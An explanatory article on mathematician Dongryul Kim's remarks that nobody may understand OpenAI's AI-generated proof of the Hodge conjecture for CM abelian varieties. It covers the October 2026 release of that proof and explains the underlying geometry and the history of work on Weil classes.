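# Dongryul Kim on working with a proof that no one may understand

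## What Kim said, and about which proof

Dongryul Kim is a number theorist in London. In late November 2026 the Financial Times quoted Kim about a mathematical proof that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had released in October. One of OpenAI's AI models had produced the proof. It settles a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a geometry problem that the British mathematician W. V. D. Hodge presented to the International Congress of Mathematicians in 1950. Roughly, the conjecture concerns spaces defined by polynomial equations. It predicts when a feature that shows up in the topology and calculus of such a space must come from actual shapes inside it that are also defined by polynomial equations.

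The new theorem made Kim's research easier, but Kim did not know whether anybody understood the proof. In the past, whoever found a proof could nearly always explain it. When a model finds the proof, there may be nobody who can explain it, and anyone who wants to use the theorem still has to decide how far to rely on it.

### Proofs, preprints and Lean

A conjecture is a precise statement that mathematicians suspect is true but cannot yet prove. A proof is a chain of logical steps that starts from accepted facts and ends at the statement. Once someone proves a conjecture, it becomes a theorem.

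Take the claim that the product of two odd numbers is always odd. Trying examples will never finish the job, because there are infinitely many pairs to try. But every odd number is one more than an even number, so it has the form 2*a* + 1, and

(2*a* + 1)(2*b* + 1) = 2(2*ab* + *a* + *b*) + 1,

which is again one more than an even number. That line disposes of every pair at once. It also gives a reason, and a reason is useful in a way that a bare verdict is not. In Fortune (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, leans on the same fact: told that 131 times 137 is four million, Buzzard needs no calculator to reject the answer, since two odd numbers cannot multiply to an even one.

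Research proofs are seldom so short. A great one can run to hundreds of pages, according to Fortune, and take months of explaining before experts trust it. Much of that explaining happens while the proof is a preprint, a paper put online before a journal has had specialists referee it. Mathematicians read and cite preprints freely, and refereeing can take a year or more, so early trust in a result tends to rest on the authors' record, their answers to questions at seminars, and whether the argument fits what people in the area already know. A preprint by an AI model lacks most of this support, and readers can't ask its author to explain a step.

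Another way to establish trust in a proof is to use Lean, a programming language in which someone can write a statement and its proof in such detail that a small program can check every step. For the theorem about odd numbers, the writer would define "odd" and supply the number 2*ab* + *a* + *b*, and Lean would check the algebra. Mathematicians call translating a proof into code like this formalisation. It can take a lot of work in advanced geometry, because the definitions and earlier theorems a proof relies on need translating too.

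A proof in Lean can be certain and still explain very little to a human reader. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had worked with the company's model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 problem about how the prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean and no conventional paper in English. The day after Alpöge's announcement, a group of independent mathematicians announced that they had run several proof-checkers over the code and found every step valid. Kim was talking about a different proof, which came out as a paper in ordinary mathematical prose with no Lean version.

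### Kim's remarks

The Financial Times report appeared on 28 November 2026. Four Russian-language outlets relayed it that afternoon, within an hour of one another, with Kim's words translated into Russian. The fullest of the four articles is Век's *Математики не всегда понимают доказательства, которые находит ИИ* (2026).

Kim first said that OpenAI's proof had removed a number of technical difficulties from Kim's work. Мамров (2026), in *Математики не смогли понять доказательства теорем века от ИИ*, also reports this and adds that the result simplified the work. Difficulties of this kind often come from a missing theorem. A researcher who wants to use a statement that nobody has proved can assume it and publish a result that holds only if the statement is true, or can look for a longer argument that avoids it. Once someone proves the statement, the assumption or the longer argument is no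 longer needed. It is unclear which of these applied to Kim, because none of the four reports of Kim's remarks names the paper or project that became simpler. They also don't mention any work Kim has already published that depends on the new theorem.

Kim then said that, from a purely mathematical standpoint, it is good that the problem now has a solution. Kim did not discuss other standpoints in the remarks that the outlets carried. Мамров also relays worries about mathematicians becoming redundant and about intellectual property, but these come from the newspaper's account of the profession at large.

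The third remark made the headlines. More than seven weeks after the proof's release, Kim still did not know whether anyone understood it. Some headlines went further than this. Мамров's was that mathematicians had been unable to understand such proofs, and Life.ru's *Ответ есть, а объяснения нет* (2026) translates as "There is an answer, but no explanation." A specialist may have worked through the whole argument without Kim hearing of it. Still, Kim had a direct use for the theorem and every reason to look for someone who could explain it, so the remark carries more weight than it would from a bystander.

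Kim's remark is also about understanding, and Kim did not call the proof wrong. All four outlets, including the shortest relay, RT's *FT* (2026), report that the proof still awaited checking. But they say so in their own narration, outside the words they attribute to Kim, and leave open whether the point came from Kim or from the newspaper. Correctness and understanding are easy to confuse. Век opens its article by saying that specialists often cannot check whether AI proofs are correct, and a few lines later illustrates this with Kim's remark about whether anyone understands one.

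Last, Kim said that this puts everyone in a very strange position. Life.ru and RT leave the sentence out. In Век and Мамров it comes right after the remark about understanding, so the strangeness lies in how the solution came about and in the doubt about whether anybody understands it. Kim did not explain further, at least in what the outlets reported, but Kim's first remark suggests part of the reason. The theorem is already useful to Kim, and using it means basing one's own work on an argument that nobody Kim knows of can explain.

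### Who Kim is

Of the reports that relay Kim's remarks, Век describes Kim as a researcher from London, and the others describe Kim as a specialist in number theory. Both descriptions fit the Dongryul Kim who wrote on a personal web page in April 2026 about being a fifth-year doctoral student at Stanford, advised by Richard Taylor and Pol van Hoften, and about moving to Imperial College London in September. The page does not give the title of the new post, but a postdoctoral research position would be usual at that stage and would fit Век's description.

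None of the outlets connects Kim with Imperial, so the identification is an inference, but a fairly safe one. Kim's stated interests are number theory and algebraic geometry, especially *p*-adic geometric objects (geometry over number systems built around divisibility by a prime *p*) that mathematicians use in the Langlands programme, a set of conjectures linking number theory with the study of symmetry. Abelian varieties, the subject of the October theorem, appear throughout that area. The Financial Times also quoted Ana Caraiani, a professor of mathematics at Imperial, in the same article.

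Kim's page has a warning that the topologist Dongryul M. Kim is somebody else, as is the singer-songwriter Kim Dong-ryul. The papers listed there are all by Kim the number theorist. They range from early work on error-correcting codes to *Igusa Stacks and the Cohomology of Shimura Varieties II* (2026), a study of Shimura varieties that Kim wrote with Daniels, van Hoften and one other author.

### The October release

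OpenAI published the proof on 6 October 2026 in a very large batch covering a broad range of new results from an internal frontier model. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company put the papers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with Lean formalisations and rules for revising and citing the papers. It had taken advice on the release from an independent group on mathematics and AI at the Institute for Advanced Study. There were 722 papers in 372 groups, as TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported, and OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it published something on roughly one in eleven. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reported in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI presented 63 per cent of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved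 in special cases, and that 42 per cent came with a complete Lean proof. Only 21 per cent of the results were counterexamples; most established or refuted a general statement. OpenAI said that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to Dent (2026) in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Leech and colleagues estimated that a result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, or very roughly $100 to $1,000. They also found that OpenAI had disclosed its prompts, and summaries of the model's attempts, for just ten of the proofs. Some papers soon needed repair or withdrawal. None of the results solved a Millennium Prize Problem, as The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) pointed out. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of those seven problems in 2000, and they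 include the full Hodge conjecture but not its special cases.

Three of the four relays say only that the proof that helped Kim was of a special case of the Hodge conjecture. Век names the case as the rational Hodge conjecture for CM abelian varieties. An abelian variety is a many-dimensional relative of the doughnut surface, defined by polynomial equations, and CM ("complex multiplication") means that it has as many symmetries as its dimension allows. The same name appears at entry 032 of *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of the October release, so there is little doubt about which paper Kim meant.

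The survey labels the entry "not formalized". Like most proofs in the release, this one had no complete Lean version, so a reader who could not follow the prose had no machine check to rely on. The entry also notes that OpenAI's repository describes the proof as one of only two results that the company obtained outside its fixed computation procedure. The figures for a typical result, three hours and a single prompt, may therefore not apply to it.

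Other mathematics already depends on the proof. The survey found that related papers in the release use the theorem but contribute nothing to its proof, so a mistake in entry 032 would undermine them too. Outside the release, *The Tate conjecture for abelian fourfolds* (2026), a paper from the same month as Kim's remarks, cites the October proof and treats the CM case as proved, without reservation. It does the same for a statement about abelian varieties over finite fields that James Milne showed in 1999 to follow from the CM case.

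## What the theorem says

The theorem is that the Hodge conjecture with rational coefficients is true for every complex abelian variety with complex multiplication. This wording follows 机器之心's *翻完OpenAI的722篇数学手稿，我们挑出了最重的30道名题* (2026), a Chinese-language overview of the most famous problems in the October release.

Explaining the line takes some geometry, but for CM abelian varieties much of that geometry reduces to counting finite sets. We can use the count to tell which part of the conjecture a theorem from the 1920s already settles and which part needs something new.

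### Complex tori and abelian varieties

Gluing the opposite edges of a parallelogram gives a torus, the surface of a doughnut. To do this with complex numbers, we start with a lattice Λ in the complex plane C, which is a regular grid of all whole-number combinations of two complex numbers that are not on the same line through 0. We then treat two complex numbers as the same point if their difference lies in Λ. The result is a complex torus, written C/Λ. It looks like a surface, but its complex dimension is one because a single complex number is enough to locate a point on it.

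In dimension *g* there are *g* complex coordinates instead of one. The space Cᵍ has 2*g* real dimensions, so the lattice needs 2*g* generators.

An abelian variety is a complex torus that polynomial equations can define. In dimension one every torus qualifies, and the result is an elliptic curve, with an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ − *x*. From dimension two onwards most tori fail. The test goes back to Bernhard Riemann. A torus passes if there is a rule *B* that assigns a whole number *B*(*u*, *v*) to each pair of lattice vectors and has these properties:

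- *B* is additive in *u* and in *v*, and *B*(*v*, *u*) = −*B*(*u*, *v*).
- After one extends *B* from the lattice to all of Cᵍ, multiplying both *u* and *v* by the imaginary unit *i* leaves its value unchanged.
- *B*(*u*, *iu*) is positive whenever *u* is not zero.

Such a rule is called a polarisation. In dimension one, one such rule is the signed area of the parallelogram with sides *u* and *v*, divided by the area of one cell of the grid. In dimension two, a lattice chosen at random already has no such rule.

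In *A Survey of the Hodge Conjecture for Abelian Varieties*, Gordon instead defines an abelian variety algebraically, as a complete connected algebraic group. "Group" means that one can add its points, and "complete" means, roughly, that no points are missing at infinity. Over the complex numbers, both definitions give the same objects, and the addition is ordinary addition of coordinates in Cᵍ.

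### Cohomology and Hodge classes

Cohomology describes the shape of a space by attaching numbers to closed pieces inside it. On a torus, a straight path from 0 to a lattice vector becomes a closed loop, because its two ends are the same point. A class in the first cohomology group, *H*¹, attaches a rational number to every lattice vector, and does so additively. Its values on the lattice's 2*g* generators determine all the others, so *H*¹ has dimension 2*g*. On the doughnut, two numbers determine a class, one for going round the ring and one for going through the hole.

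A class in *H*ʳ assigns a rational number to every list of *r* lattice vectors, which together span a closed *r*-dimensional piece of the torus. This number is additive in each vector and changes sign when two vectors are swapped. The dimension of *H*ʳ is therefore the number of ways to choose *r* generators out of 2*g*. For a torus of complex dimension four, *H*⁴ has dimension 70, since there are 70 ways to choose four of eight generators. Multiplying a class in *H*ʳ by a class in *H*ˢ gives a class in *H*ʳ⁺ˢ, and a class in *H*¹ times itself is zero.

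So far the complex structure plays no part, and any two tori of the same dimension have the same cohomology. The complex structure matters once classes may take complex values. Let d*z*₁ be the class in *H*¹ that sends a lattice vector to its first complex coordinate, and let d*z̄*₁ send it to the complex conjugate of that coordinate. Together with their counterparts for the other coordinates, these form a basis of *H*¹. A product of *p* of the d*z*'s and *q* of the d*z̄*'s has type (*p*, *q*). Every class in *H*ʳ splits in exactly one way into pieces whose types satisfy *p* + *q* = *r*, called its Hodge decomposition. On a four-dimensional torus, the types (4,0), (3,1), (2,2), (1,3) and (0,4) take up 1, 16, 36, 16 and 1 of the 70 dimensions of *H*⁴.

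A Hodge class is a class in *H*²ᵖ that takes only rational values and is purely of type (*p*, *p*). Each condition is easy to satisfy alone, but satisfying both is something of a coincidence, because the d*z*'s usually take irrational values and some combination of their products has to be rational on every list of lattice vectors. On a typical two-dimensional torus, the only Hodge class in *H*² is zero. An abelian variety always has a nonzero one, its polarisation. The requirement about multiplying by *i* means that the polarisation has type (1,1).

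### Algebraic cycles and the conjecture

A subvariety is a shape inside a larger variety, defined by further polynomial equations. Its codimension is the larger variety's complex dimension minus its own, so a surface inside a four-dimensional abelian variety has codimension two. An algebraic cycle is a formal combination of subvarieties of the same codimension, such as three copies of one surface minus half of another.

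Each subvariety of codimension *p* has a class in *H*²ᵖ. The value of this class on a closed piece of real dimension 2*p* is the number of times the piece crosses the subvariety, counted with signs. These values are whole numbers, so the class is rational. On a subvariety of complex dimension *d*, at most *d* of the d*z*'s and *d* of the d*z̄*'s are independent, so a product with more than *d* of either vanishes. Only products with *d* of each can have a nonzero integral over the subvariety, so its class has type (*p*, *p*).

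Every algebraic cycle therefore gives a Hodge class. The Hodge conjecture is the converse, that on any smooth variety defined by polynomial equations in projective space, every Hodge class is the class of an algebraic cycle with rational coefficients. A Hodge class is a list of numbers satisfying linear conditions, which a computer could check. Proving the conjecture for that class is hard because it requires showing that certain shapes exist, and the list contains no equations for them.

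Solomon Lefschetz proved the case *p* = 1 in the 1920s, a generation before Hodge's lecture. He showed that every Hodge class in *H*² comes from a divisor, which is a combination of subvarieties of codimension one. Suppose a Hodge class *B* on an abelian variety takes whole-number values and is positive in the way a polarisation is. Then there are functions on Cᵍ, called theta functions, that change only by a nonzero factor, determined by *B*, when one moves by a lattice vector. The zeros of such a function therefore repeat along the lattice and define a subvariety of the torus whose class is *B*. If *B* is not positive, one adds a large enough multiple of a polarisation to make it positive, finds a divisor for the sum, and subtracts a divisor for the multiple.

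Divisors also give cycles of higher codimension. If two classes come from algebraic cycles, their product comes from the intersection of those cycles, after one is moved so that they cross cleanly. On an abelian variety, every sum of products of divisor classes is therefore the class of an algebraic cycle. According to Cao's *André Weil and the Hodge Conjecture*, David Mumford and John Tate hoped in the 1960s that classes in *H*² generated all the Hodge classes on abelian varieties. The Hodge conjecture for abelian varieties would then follow from Lefschetz's theorem. Mumford then found a four-dimensional CM abelian variety with Hodge classes in *H*⁴ that are not combinations of products of divisor classes. Gordon calls such classes exceptional.

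This can first happen in dimension four. A companion theorem of Lefschetz's matches the Hodge classes in *H*² with those in degree 2*g* − 2, which correspond to curves. That covers every remaining degree when *g* is at most three, but leaves out *H*⁴ when *g* = 4.

### Complex multiplication

On an elliptic curve C/Λ, multiplication by a complex number α makes sense only if it takes every point of the grid Λ to a point of Λ. Whole numbers always do this, and for most grids they are the only numbers that do.

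The grid Z[*i*], the numbers *a* + *bi* with *a* and *b* whole, is an exception. It is made of unit squares, so multiplying by *i*, which is a quarter-turn, takes it to itself. The elliptic curve C/Z[*i*] therefore allows multiplication by *i*, and hence by every number in Z[*i*]. On the equation *y*² = *x*³ − *x*, the quarter-turn is the map that sends (*x*, *y*) to (−*x*, *iy*), which changes the sign of both sides. Mathematicians say that this curve has complex multiplication. Its "symmetries", technically called endomorphisms, need not be reversible. For example, multiplication by 1 + *i* sends two points to each point.

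The extra symmetry also splits the cohomology into two parts. Multiplication by *i* scales the class d*z* by *i* and the class d*z̄* by −*i*. These factors correspond to the two ways to place the number field Q(*i*), the numbers *a* + *bi* with *a* and *b* rational, inside the complex numbers, one sending *i* to *i* and the other sending *i* to −*i*.

In higher dimensions, a CM field *E* takes the place of Q(*i*). It is a number field, so its elements are the rational combinations of the powers of one root of a polynomial with rational coefficients. An embedding of *E* is a way of placing it inside the complex numbers, and a field of degree 2*g* has 2*g* embeddings. De Gaay Fortman (2026), in *Hodge classes on abelian varieties of split Weil type*, defines a CM field as one with an operation that becomes complex conjugation under every embedding. For Q(*i*), this operation swaps *i* and −*i*.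 The 2*g* embeddings of *E* then form *g* complex conjugate pairs.

The construction of an abelian variety starts with a choice of one embedding from each pair. The chosen half, Φ, is the CM type. Each algebraic integer of *E* (these correspond to Z[*i*] in Q(*i*)) then gives a point of Cᵍ whose *g* coordinates are its images under the embeddings in Φ. These points form a lattice, and the quotient of Cᵍ by it is an abelian variety on which the integers of *E* act by multiplication. If *E* is Q(*i*) and Φ contains only the embedding that sends *i* to itself, the construction gives back C/Z[*i*].

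A field that acts on an abelian variety of dimension *g* in this way has degree at most 2*g*, because it also acts on *H*¹, which has dimension 2*g*. For CM abelian varieties, the degree is exactly 2*g*. De Gaay Fortman's full definition also includes products of such varieties, and anything that differs from a product only by a finite-to-one map. Such maps don't change cohomology with rational coefficients.

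### The counting rule

Let *S* be the set of all 2*g* embeddings of *E*. The action of *E* splits *H*¹ with complex coefficients into 2*g* lines, one for each *s* in *S*. On the line for *s*, each *e* in *E* acts as multiplication by *s*(*e*). The line has type (1,0) if *s* is in Φ and (0,1) otherwise.

Multiplying lines gives the higher cohomology groups. Each subset *D* of *S* with *r* elements corresponds to one line in *H*ʳ, and these lines span *H*ʳ. The line has type (*a*, *b*), where *a* is the number of elements of *D* in Φ and *b* is the number outside Φ. A line in *H*²ᵖ therefore has type (*p*, *p*) exactly when half of the elements of *D* lie in Φ.

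The remaining question is which combinations of lines take rational values. The Galois group consists of the rearrangements of the roots of polynomials with rational coefficients that preserve every algebraic relation among them. For example, some of its elements swap √2 with −√2. A number is rational exactly when every element of the group fixes it. The group also permutes the embeddings in *S*, so it carries each subset *D* to other subsets, called its conjugates. Suppose a class with rational values has a nonzero part on the line of *D*. Applying an element of the group to the values leaves the class unchanged but carries that part to the line of a conjugate of *D*, so the class must have a nonzero part on the line of every conjugate. If it is a Hodge class, each of these lines must have type (*p*, *p*).

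The resulting rule is due to Pohlmann in 1968 and appears, with a short proof, in Milne (2022), in *Hodge classes on abelian varieties*:

*The dimension of the space of Hodge classes in H²ᵖ is the number of subsets D of S with 2p elements such that every Galois conjugate of D has exactly p elements in Φ.*

The argument above shows that no other subsets can contribute. For the converse, Milne takes a vector on the line of a subset that passes the test, multiplies it by an algebraic number *u*, and adds up all the Galois conjugates of the product. The Galois group only reorders the terms, so the sum is rational. Every term has type (*p*, *p*), so the sum is a Hodge class. Different choices of *u* give enough Hodge classes to write the original vector as a combination of them. Each passing subset therefore contributes one dimension, although nonzero rational classes usually appear only in the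 span of its line and the conjugate lines, not on its line alone.

A pair made up of an embedding and its complex conjugate always passes the test, because exactly one of the two is in Φ and the Galois group sends conjugate pairs to conjugate pairs. These pairs account for the Hodge classes in *H*², which come from divisors by Lefschetz's theorem. The classes given by a union of *p* conjugate pairs then come from products of *p* divisors. Any Hodge classes that don't come from divisors must therefore come from subsets that pass the test but aren't unions of conjugate pairs.

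### A worked example in dimension four

Let *F* = Q(*α*), where *α* is a root of *x*⁴ − 4*x*² − *x* + 1. All four roots are real, and the Galois group can permute them in all 24 ways. Let *K* = Q(*i*), and let *E* = *FK*, which has degree eight. An embedding of *E* is determined by which of the four roots, numbered 1 to 4, it sends *α* to, and by whether it sends *i* to itself (+) or to −*i* (−). The eight embeddings are therefore (1,+), (1,−), (2,+), (2,−), …, (4,+), (4,−).

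Complex conjugation fixes the real roots and changes the sign, so (1,+) and (1,−) are a conjugate pair. The Galois group has 48 elements. Each one permutes the four numbers, in any way, and flips either all of the signs or none, because the sign only records what happens to *i*.

For the CM type take

Φ = {(1,+), (2,+), (3,−), (4,−)},

which has one member of each pair. The abelian variety *A* that results has dimension four. Its *H*¹ has dimension 8 and its *H*⁴ has dimension 70.

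The divisor classes are the Hodge classes in *H*², which come from the two-element subsets that pass the test. Of the 28 two-element subsets, the four conjugate pairs pass. In any other subset, the two elements have different numbers. If their signs agree, some conjugate of the subset is {(1,+), (2,+)}, and if their signs differ, some conjugate is {(1,+), (3,−)}. Both of these have two elements in Φ, and the test requires exactly one, so the subset fails. The space of Hodge classes in *H*² therefore has dimension four, with one dimension for each conjugate pair.

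In *H*⁴ the subsets have four elements, and each conjugate of a subset must have two elements in Φ. The subsets are easiest to sort by how many conjugate pairs they contain.

Six subsets consist of two full pairs, such as {(1,+), (1,−), (2,+), (2,−)}. Each pair always has one element in Φ, so all six pass.

Another 48 contain one full pair and two single embeddings. The pair contributes one element of Φ, so exactly one of the two singles would have to lie in Φ for every conjugate. For each of the 48, some shuffle breaks this, so none of them passes. For example, {(1,+), (1,−), (2,+), (3,+)} has two elements in Φ and so has type (2,2), but swapping 1 and 3 turns it into {(3,+), (3,−), (2,+), (1,+)}, which has three.

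The last 16 subsets contain no pair, so each has one embedding for each number, with either sign. If three signs agree and one differs, the subset has 1 or 3 elements in Φ, not 2, so it fails. If there are two plus signs and two minus signs, some shuffle turns the subset into Φ itself, which puts all four elements in Φ, so it fails too. The remaining two subsets have four plus signs and four minus signs, respectively. Both pass, because each has two elements in Φ, shuffling the numbers changes neither, and flipping the signs exchanges them.

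| Make-up of the subset | Subsets | With type (2,2) | Passing for every conjugate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two conjugate pairs | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| One pair and two single embeddings | 48 | 24 | 0 |
| No conjugate pair | 16 | 6 | 2 |
| Total | 70 | 36 | 8 |

Of the 70 dimensions, 36 have the right type, and only 8 remain when the values must also be rational. Six of the eight come from products of the four divisor classes, taken two at a time, and the other two do not.

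The Hodge conjecture is hard here when Φ has two signs of each kind, but changing one sign makes it easy. If (3,−) becomes (3,+), the subset with four plus signs has three elements in Φ and type (3,1). Both extra classes disappear, the count falls to six, and the conjecture for the new variety follows from Lefschetz's theorem. If (4,−) also becomes (4,+), all four signs in Φ are plus, and the variety is, up to a finite-to-one map, a product of four copies of the elliptic curve C/Z[*i*]. All 36 classes of type (2,2) then contribute Hodge classes, but the conjecture is still easy because sets such as {(1,+), (2,−)} now pass the test in *H*² and supply the extra divisors.

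### Weil classes, and why they are hard

The two extra classes in the example exist only because of *K*. Multiplication by *i* in *K* acts as *i* on two of the four complex directions of *A* and as −*i* on the other two. The group *H*¹ has dimension eight over the rational numbers, but dimension four over *K*. Multiplying four independent classes over *K* therefore gives a space of dimension one over *K*, which has dimension two over the rational numbers. The all-plus and all-minus subsets describe this space, and it has type (2,2) because the directions divide evenly between *i* and −*i*.

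That argument did not use *F*, as André Weil saw in 1965 when Tate told him of Mumford's example. Cao recounts that Weil quickly recognised the example as one of a four-dimensional family of abelian varieties, all with an action of an imaginary quadratic field such as Q(*i*) that divides the complex directions evenly. The Hodge classes this symmetry produces are now called Weil classes. Milne's definition, which follows Pierre Deligne, allows any CM field in place of the quadratic one. If *H*¹ has dimension *d* over the field, and each embedding of the field accounts for the same number of complex directions, then the products of *d* classes over the field are Weil classes, which lie in *H*ᵈ.

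For the abelian variety *A* in the example, the Weil classes are not combinations of products of divisors. Such products only involve subsets made up of conjugate pairs, and the all-plus subset contains no pair. The Hodge conjecture therefore predicts that *A* contains a surface whose cohomology class is not a combination of intersections of divisors. The count doesn't show how to find this surface. The class comes from two plus signs balancing two minus signs, and there is no theta function in *H*⁴ whose zeros would give a surface with that class.

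One such surface would be enough, so the whole difficulty is in finding it. The symmetries of *A* turn the surface into further algebraic cycles, and a suitable combination of these cancels the part that comes from divisors and leaves a nonzero Weil class. The space of Weil classes has dimension one over *K*, so the action of *K* then produces the rest.

Weil came to doubt that these surfaces exist. If symmetry alone can produce the classes, there is no obvious reason why polynomial equations should produce matching shapes. Weil told Tate that it was up to those who believed the conjecture to exhibit the cycles, and set out to show that there were none. Weil later wrote, in Cao's translation, that there was "not the slightest reason to believe it". A single Weil class without a cycle would have disproved the Hodge conjecture, but Weil never found one. Cao also relays Milne's remark that abelian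 varieties should have been among the easier cases, and that fifty years without a proof for the Weil classes had weakened confidence in the whole conjecture.

By the October release, geometers had found cycles for the Weil classes in dimension four by other means, so the example above was no longer open. The October theorem covers CM abelian varieties of every dimension, where there are many more exceptional classes. Gordon credits Dodson and others with numerous CM examples. Not all of these classes are Weil classes on the variety where they occur, but Yves André proved in 1992 that every Hodge class on a CM abelian variety *A* is a sum of Weil classes carried back along maps from *A* to other abelian varieties. Carrying a class back along a map takes algebraic cycles to algebraic cycles.

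André's maps lead only to abelian varieties of "split Weil type". These satisfy the extra condition that the polarisation comes from a form over the CM field that vanishes identically on some subspace of half the full dimension. De Gaay Fortman deduces that if the Weil classes on these varieties come from algebraic cycles, the Hodge conjecture holds for all CM abelian varieties. Someone who understood the October proof could presumably say where those cycles come from, or at least why they must exist.

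### What the theorem does not cover

Most abelian varieties have no complex multiplication (CM). The elliptic curve whose lattice is generated by 1 and τ has CM only if τ solves a quadratic equation with rational coefficients, and there are only countably many such τ. Polarised abelian varieties of dimension four form families with ten complex parameters, and only countably many members of each family have CM.

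The Hodge conjecture holds for an abelian variety chosen at random, because its only Hodge classes are multiples of powers of the polarisation. The October theorem leaves out the abelian varieties with enough symmetry to have exceptional classes but too little to have CM. Most members of Weil's four-parameter family are like this.

CM abelian varieties are dense in such a family, but density alone does not extend the theorem to every member. The cycles on the CM members could have higher and higher degree as one approaches a given variety, and then they need not converge to a cycle on it. Extending the theorem would require a principle that carries a cycle from one member to the rest, such as the variational Hodge conjecture. This conjecture states that if a rational class extends over a connected family and comes from an algebraic cycle on one member, it comes from an algebraic cycle on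 every member. Milne explains that it would imply the Hodge conjecture for all abelian varieties. The October theorem is about individual CM varieties and does not include the variational conjecture.

The Hodge conjecture concerns all smooth projective varieties, and the theorem does not apply to most of those that are not abelian. The result extends to a few of them because their cohomology comes from CM abelian varieties. The standard examples are the Fermat hypersurfaces, higher-dimensional versions of the curve *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ = 1.

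The October theorem uses rational coefficients. A stronger form of the conjecture said that every Hodge class with whole-number values comes from a cycle with whole-number coefficients. Michael Atiyah and Friedrich Hirzebruch disproved it in the early 1960s. In 2025 Philip Engel, Olivier de Gaay Fortman and Stefan Schreieder showed that it fails even for abelian varieties, with counterexamples that do not have CM. For a whole-number Hodge class on a CM abelian variety, the theorem guarantees only that some multiple of the class comes from a whole-number combination of subvarieties. It puts no limit on the size of that multiple, which could be two or a million.

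## How the theorem was approached, and how OpenAI's proof goes

Mumford's fourfold first appeared in print in Pohlmann's 1968 paper, which also contains the counting rule. Weil published the wider family in the late 1970s. *The Tate conjecture for abelian fourfolds* recounts how Tankeev in 1982, and Moonen and Zarhin in the 1990s, reduced the Hodge conjecture for abelian varieties of dimension at most five to the Weil classes on fourfolds. Finding surfaces for those classes would therefore prove the conjecture for all of these varieties.

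Some people still took Weil's doubts seriously in 2026. Cao opens the article on Weil with a rumour that OpenAI might have constructed a counterexample. The October theorem instead supplies cycles for many of the classes that Weil distrusted.

### Deligne's theorem of 1982

Pierre Deligne found a way to test Hodge classes without looking for cycles. The test uses the automorphisms of the complex numbers, rearrangements σ of C that respect addition and multiplication. Complex conjugation is one of infinitely many. Some swap √2 with −√2, and only conjugation and the identity are continuous.

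Applying σ to the coefficients in the equations of an abelian variety *A* gives another abelian variety, σ*A*. For example, if *A* is the elliptic curve *y*² = *x*³ + √2*x* + 1 and σ swaps √2 with −√2, then σ*A* is *y*² = *x*³ − √2*x* + 1. In the same way, σ takes subvarieties of *A* to subvarieties of σ*A*. It also takes cohomology classes of *A* to cohomology classes of σ*A*, because these classes can be described by differential forms with algebraic formulas, and σ can be applied to the coefficients.

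Applying σ causes no trouble with the type of a class, but it may not preserve rationality. Whether a class is rational depends on its integrals over closed pieces of *A*, and a discontinuous σ doesn't carry those pieces to closed pieces of σ*A*. So a class with rational values on *A* could in principle turn into one with transcendental values on σ*A*. This can't happen to the class of an algebraic cycle, since σ takes it to the class of another algebraic cycle. If the Hodge conjecture is true, it can't happen to any Hodge class.

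Deligne proved in 1982 that every Hodge class on an abelian variety is "absolutely Hodge", meaning that it remains a Hodge class under every σ. A counterexample would have refuted the Hodge conjecture, so the theorem was evidence against Weil's view. It shows that the classes behave in this respect as they would if the cycles existed, but it doesn't produce any subvarieties.

The proof also shows where an attempt at the conjecture itself would get stuck. Deligne puts the abelian variety in a connected family in which the chosen class stays a Hodge class on every member and some member has CM. By a result known as Principle B, a class that is Hodge throughout a connected family and absolutely Hodge on one member is absolutely Hodge on all of them, so it is enough to treat the CM case. There Deligne used an early version of the reduction to split Weil classes. André later sharpened this reduction,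 and Milne gives a shorter proof of it.

Finally, each split Weil class belongs to a family with a member that is easy to describe. For fourfolds with *K* = Q(*i*), we can take the product *A*₀ × *A*₀ for any abelian surface *A*₀ and let *i* act by (*x*, *y*) ↦ (−*y*, *x*). This product contains the surface {0} × *A*₀. Moving that surface by elements of *K* and taking a suitable combination of the results gives the Weil classes. They are therefore algebraic on this member, hence absolutely Hodge, and by Principle B they are absolutely Hodge on every other member too.

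If "absolutely Hodge" is replaced with "algebraic", Principle B becomes the variational Hodge conjecture, for which Deligne had no proof. So after 1982 geometers had algebraic cycles on one member of each family but no general way to extend them to the others. When *A*₀ × *A*₀ deforms into a variety that is no longer a product, the Weil classes remain Hodge classes, but the surface {0} × *A*₀, which showed they were algebraic on the product, does not extend to the new variety.

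Milne notes another way to close the gap. Abdulali and André showed that Grothendieck's standard conjecture of Lefschetz type, which predicts that certain natural maps between cohomology groups come from algebraic cycles, would imply the Hodge conjecture for all abelian varieties. The standard conjecture was not obviously easier to prove.

### Markman's cycles, and what remained

Eyal Markman closed the gap in low dimensions by using sheaves, which generalise vector bundles. A sheaf on an abelian variety has Chern classes, which are always classes of algebraic cycles. A well-chosen sheaf can also deform along with the variety in cases where a surface can't. On the special members of Weil's families, Markman looked for sheaves whose Chern classes yield the Weil classes and that satisfy semiregularity, a known condition that lets them deform. As such a sheaf deforms with the variety, the Weil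 classes remain algebraic.

The method first worked for fourfolds of discriminant one. The discriminant is a number attached to the polarisation of a fourfold in Weil's family. When *K* = Q(*i*), it is defined only up to factors of the form *a*² + *b*², and discriminant one is the split case. Chad Schoen and Bert van Geemen had dealt with some families for particular fields *K* before Markman.

In 2025 Markman also found sheaves for split sixfolds, which settled the remaining fourfolds. One can multiply a fourfold of any discriminant by an abelian surface chosen to make the product a split sixfold, then recover the fourfold's Weil classes from the product's. Together with the earlier reductions, this proved the Hodge conjecture for all abelian varieties of dimension at most five, with or without CM.

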